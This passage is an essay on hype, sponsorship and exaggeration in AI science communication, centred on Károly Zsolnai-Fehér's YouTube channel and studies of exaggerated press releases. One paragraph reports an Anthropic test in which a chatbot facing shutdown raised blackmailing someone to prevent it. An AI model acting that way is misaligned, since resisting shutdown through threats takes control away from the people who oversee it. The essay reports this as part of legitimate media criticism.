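Enthusiasm is an attitude, while hype is a gap between what the audience takes away and what the evidence supports. A presenter can hype a system without sounding enthusiastic, for example by leaving out a serious fault. Zsolnai-Fehér combines enthusiasm and hype near the start of the Whisper episode when he says, "This is incredible and it is going to change everything". The first half of the sentence expresses his feelings, but the second is a forecast that a chart of transcription errors cannot support.

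He was just as excited in the 2017 noise-filtering episode, but he explained the method well enough for viewers to see what he was excited about.

A report can badly overstate findings without sounding enthusiastic. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, gives the example of a news headline reading "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The study behind it might have tested only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off and no tools or web search. The headline claims far more than such a study could show. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in this field generalise from a particular model to AI as a whole.

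A sound report can also have a misleading title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Even if the video explains the detail properly, people who see only the title will take it for the main finding. One video's history can't prove that the new word caused the success, but a creator could easily conclude from it that more alarming titles attract more viewers.

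### Sponsors, exclusive material and ownership

Zsolnai-Fehér's sponsors mostly sell things to people who work with AI. Lambda, which rents out computing power, sponsored the table tennis episode, and Anyscale, which sells software for running AI programs across many machines, sponsored the one on Whisper. Weights & Biases, whose tools track models during training, and Cohere, which sells language models, have sponsored other episodes. Viewers also support the channel through Patreon, a site for regular donations.

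Some of the sponsor messages are closely related to the episode's subject. After eight minutes on DALL-E 2's pictures, the host said that viewers often ask when they will get to use such techniques. He answered "Right now", with the video editor made by Runway, that episode's sponsor. In the Whisper episode, he said that OpenAI, whose model he had just praised, uses Anyscale's software.

All these companies stand to gain when more people get excited about AI, so he has a financial reason to keep viewers excited. This conflict of interest does not prove that a sponsor ever influenced his content. Proving that would require something like an altered script, a paper he dropped at a company's request, or a steady difference between sponsored and unsponsored episodes. Sponsorship also isn't needed to explain his excitement, since he said "Wow!" in the noise-filtering episode, which had no sponsor.

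Exclusive access creates a different kind of dependence. For the 2022 episode on voice cloning, NVIDIA gave him material it had given to no one else. His viewers heard results they would otherwise have missed, but NVIDIA controlled what he received, and other reviewers could not examine the material before he presented it. A presenter who hopes for another exclusive also has a reason to criticize the company less. With DALL-E 2, by contrast, he chose the inputs himself, and some of the experiments went badly. He has also interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Google's Jeff Dean, and such interviews depend on a company's goodwill too.

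Zsolnai-Fehér has given his own account of the business in a video about private equity firms, which buy companies to profit from them. These firms had been buying YouTube channels for some time. The Daily Dot's *Is the YouTube channel you're watching right now owned by private equity?* (2025) names Donut Media and Veritasium among the channels that have changed ownership. His video dates from October 2024 or later, because he mentions an interview with Nobel laureate John Jumper, who won the prize that month.

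In it, he says that investors approached him too, that such deals come with "millions and millions of dollars", and that he declined every offer and kept the channel. He wants to continue covering work that nobody else talks about, which he compares to saving endangered species. He asks who will stand up for the "broke PhD student who invented something amazing". He accepts that this approach often makes him the last to report on a paper and loses him views.

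His episode on the little-cited forest simulation paper fits that description well. The five titles from 2022 fit it less well, since four of them open with OpenAI, Google or NVIDIA, which are already well known. Five titles are a small sample, though, and he made the video at least two years later.

Because he owns the channel, no investor can order him to publish faster or chase bigger names, but he still has to deal with advertisers. According to a machine-written summary of the video *We just turned down millions of dollars here is why*, he gives sponsors no script and no veto, makes no videos dedicated to a product, and puts the sponsor's message at the end so that viewers can leave. He also says he fired a big technology company as a sponsor over its demands. The summary is unreliable, because at one point it states that he is giving up sponsorship altogether. A viewer who copied out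 his words quotes him as saying that he takes no money from "these people", meaning the investors.

The three sponsor messages described above do come at the end, but in the descriptions under those videos the sponsor's link is on the first line, above the link to the paper. The message for Anyscale, which says the product "allows teams to bring products to market faster", also sounds like marketing copy. He may have adopted the rule about scripts later, or written the line himself from the company's material. Rules for sponsors don't cover exclusives, since a company that has never bought an advertisement can still withhold its next demonstration from a critic.

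### What happens between a paper and its audience

The best-known research on how science news becomes exaggerated is about health. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. They took each paper as the baseline and looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

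- advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's;
- a claim of cause and effect where the study had found only a correlation, such as "drinking wine increases cancer risk";
- conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

Between 33% and 40% of the press releases went beyond the paper in one of these ways. Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, although journalists usually get the blame for it. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study under the same title with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that contained exaggeration in each study, split by whether the press release did too.

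| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, other releases | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern held for causes and for conclusions about people, but it disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their measure of advice was faulty. For example, if a journalist covering a study on the benefits of chocolate added a warning not to eat too much, they counted it as exaggeration. Both studies are also correlational. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently.

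Exaggeration did not clearly help press releases get news coverage. In 2011, 57% of the press releases with inflated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second study also found no significant advantage, although Dutch researchers found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

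Zsolnai-Fehér probably avoids this problem in many episodes by reading the papers themselves. But he doesn't always have a paper to read, as with the Dota 2 bot, and a company's announcement or exclusive clips can then serve the same purpose as a press release. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) studied 53 company promotional videos for generative AI products and sorted the hype in them into six patterns. A presenter who builds an episode from company footage can repeat such patterns without adding any hype of his own.

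Papers have become more promotional as well. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in papers from other fields, so a general change in scientific style doesn't fully explain the increase. A word count can't show whether a method deserved to be called novel.

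Reading past the abstract helps readers judge a paper's claims. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. This lends some support to the commenter who compared Zsolnai-Fehér to a sports commentator paraphrasing the abstract. It also fits the Whisper episode, which left out warnings that were all in the body of the paper.

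Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022) is a checklist based on their analysis of more than 50 stories from five publications, including CNN and The New York Times. Three of the pitfalls appear in the DALL-E 2 episode. Zsolnai-Fehér suggests that the program understands things as a person would ("the AI understands that", he says of the heart-shaped caustic). He predicts future progress without giving evidence for it. And when DALL-E 2 treated fingerprints on a glass as part of the liquid, he played this down as "a bit of a limitation, but a really beautiful one".

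Zsolnai-Fehér avoids some other faults of AI coverage, such as leaving caveats until the end. CNN ran a story headed "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease" about a study that found fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert called this the real message of the study, but the comment appeared only at the end of the article. Zsolnai-Fehér spent time on Whisper's poor result on clean recordings in the middle of the episode.

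The hardest pitfall for him to avoid is treating the researchers who built a tool as neutral parties. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a story that relies mainly on these researchers is likely to be too optimistic. A paper is the builders' own account of their work, so an episode about one paper has the same weakness unless he adds his own test or an outside opinion.

### When critics called alarm hype

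In 2025 the science channel SciShow published *We've Lost Control of AI*, in which Hank Green warned of catastrophe. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sponsored the episode. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the episode drew 1.8 million views, while ControlAI's own videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 in total.

The critics accused Green of frightening hype. One argued in a video that Green's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was factually wrong. He also complained that Green had left out warnings about disinformation and mass unemployment, and that talk of extinction distracts people from such problems. In *Zebras all the way down*, a draft essay, a blogger objects that all of Green's sources lead back to ControlAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, three loosely connected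 organisations. The blogger thinks their message suits big technology companies that want regulation on their own terms. Another video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, asks whether SciShow and similar channels are acting as "the PR arm for the AI industry".

Viewers who discussed the first critic's video were divided. One disliked both Green and the atomic comparison, but didn't feel misled by the omissions and thought the accusation of lying rested on the critic's own opinion about how fast AI was improving. Another thought the critic was convinced that AI would make no progress in the near future. If that was his view, he was wrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in what AI systems can do on their own, in hacking and in speeding up AI research.

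The blogger also says that Green dropped the word "extinction" when he read out a well-known statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". A viewer who defended the episode quoted the sentence with the word in it. If the blogger is right, Green made the statement milder, which doesn't fit the accusation that the video spread fear.

SciShow also doesn't seem to be a mouthpiece for the whole industry, since political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI call people who give such warnings "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. These groups say the regulation those people promote would favour one company, Anthropic, whereas the blogger thinks it would suit big technology companies in general.

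Green replied that he wants to show viewers a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI companies' hype. He said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI paid for an episode about a danger that worries it much more than him. Others with no stake in the sponsorship take the danger seriously. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, shares the fear that AI could enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement. His concern makes the episode's subject reasonable, but it does not support the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

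ControlAI had a more direct interest in what Green said than Lambda had in a robot playing table tennis. The payment is a reason to check Green's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The same goes for an upbeat episode that ends with an advertisement for computing power.

### What the excitement is good for

The best argument for Zsolnai-Fehér's tone is that it brings people to research they would never have looked at otherwise. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language-technology researchers who talk to the press, says that good public communication can build support for research funding, influence policy, and attract students who may become researchers. An excited episode about a forest simulator with 20 citations could plausibly do some of this. He also points viewers of the videos to his free university course on light transport, which is much more demanding than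 an episode.

Some evidence suggests that a drier presentation would attract fewer viewers. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos about AI, found that videos on creative and entertaining uses tended to have more views, likes and comments, while highly technical ones tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers. These are correlations, and views don't show whether anyone went on to open a paper. Cheerful AI content is also common. *Memes > Doom*, a study of YouTube and TikTok, found about three videos that embrace AI for every one that resists it, and 43% of the first group were memes and visual effects. Zsolnai-Fehér's best episodes also explain something, which funny clips made with AI usually don't.

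The case against constant excitement is that viewers can't learn much from it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found a similar problem with negativity in newspapers. They used language models to analyse 12,924 English-language articles from 2022 to 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. About 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so the regional difference doesn't by itself show a special North American worry about AI. Readers trying to judge those newspapers' views of AI had to allow for their negativity about other subjects.

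Zsolnai-Fehér says he is happy in every episode, so viewers have to discount his enthusiasm. The person who posted the buyout video on Tildes had found him a little too positive in the past, and was more struck by his anger at private equity because of it. Viewers would learn more from his praise if papers sometimes disappointed him.

The poster also noticed that he stays positive even when there may be "legitimate concerns about the organisation" behind the research. Viewers who discount his excitement still won't hear about the concerns he leaves out. When he tested DALL-E 2 on Reynante Martinez's scene, he called Martinez a master and linked to his website, but he did not ask how Martinez's living would be affected if a program could produce comparable scenes on request.
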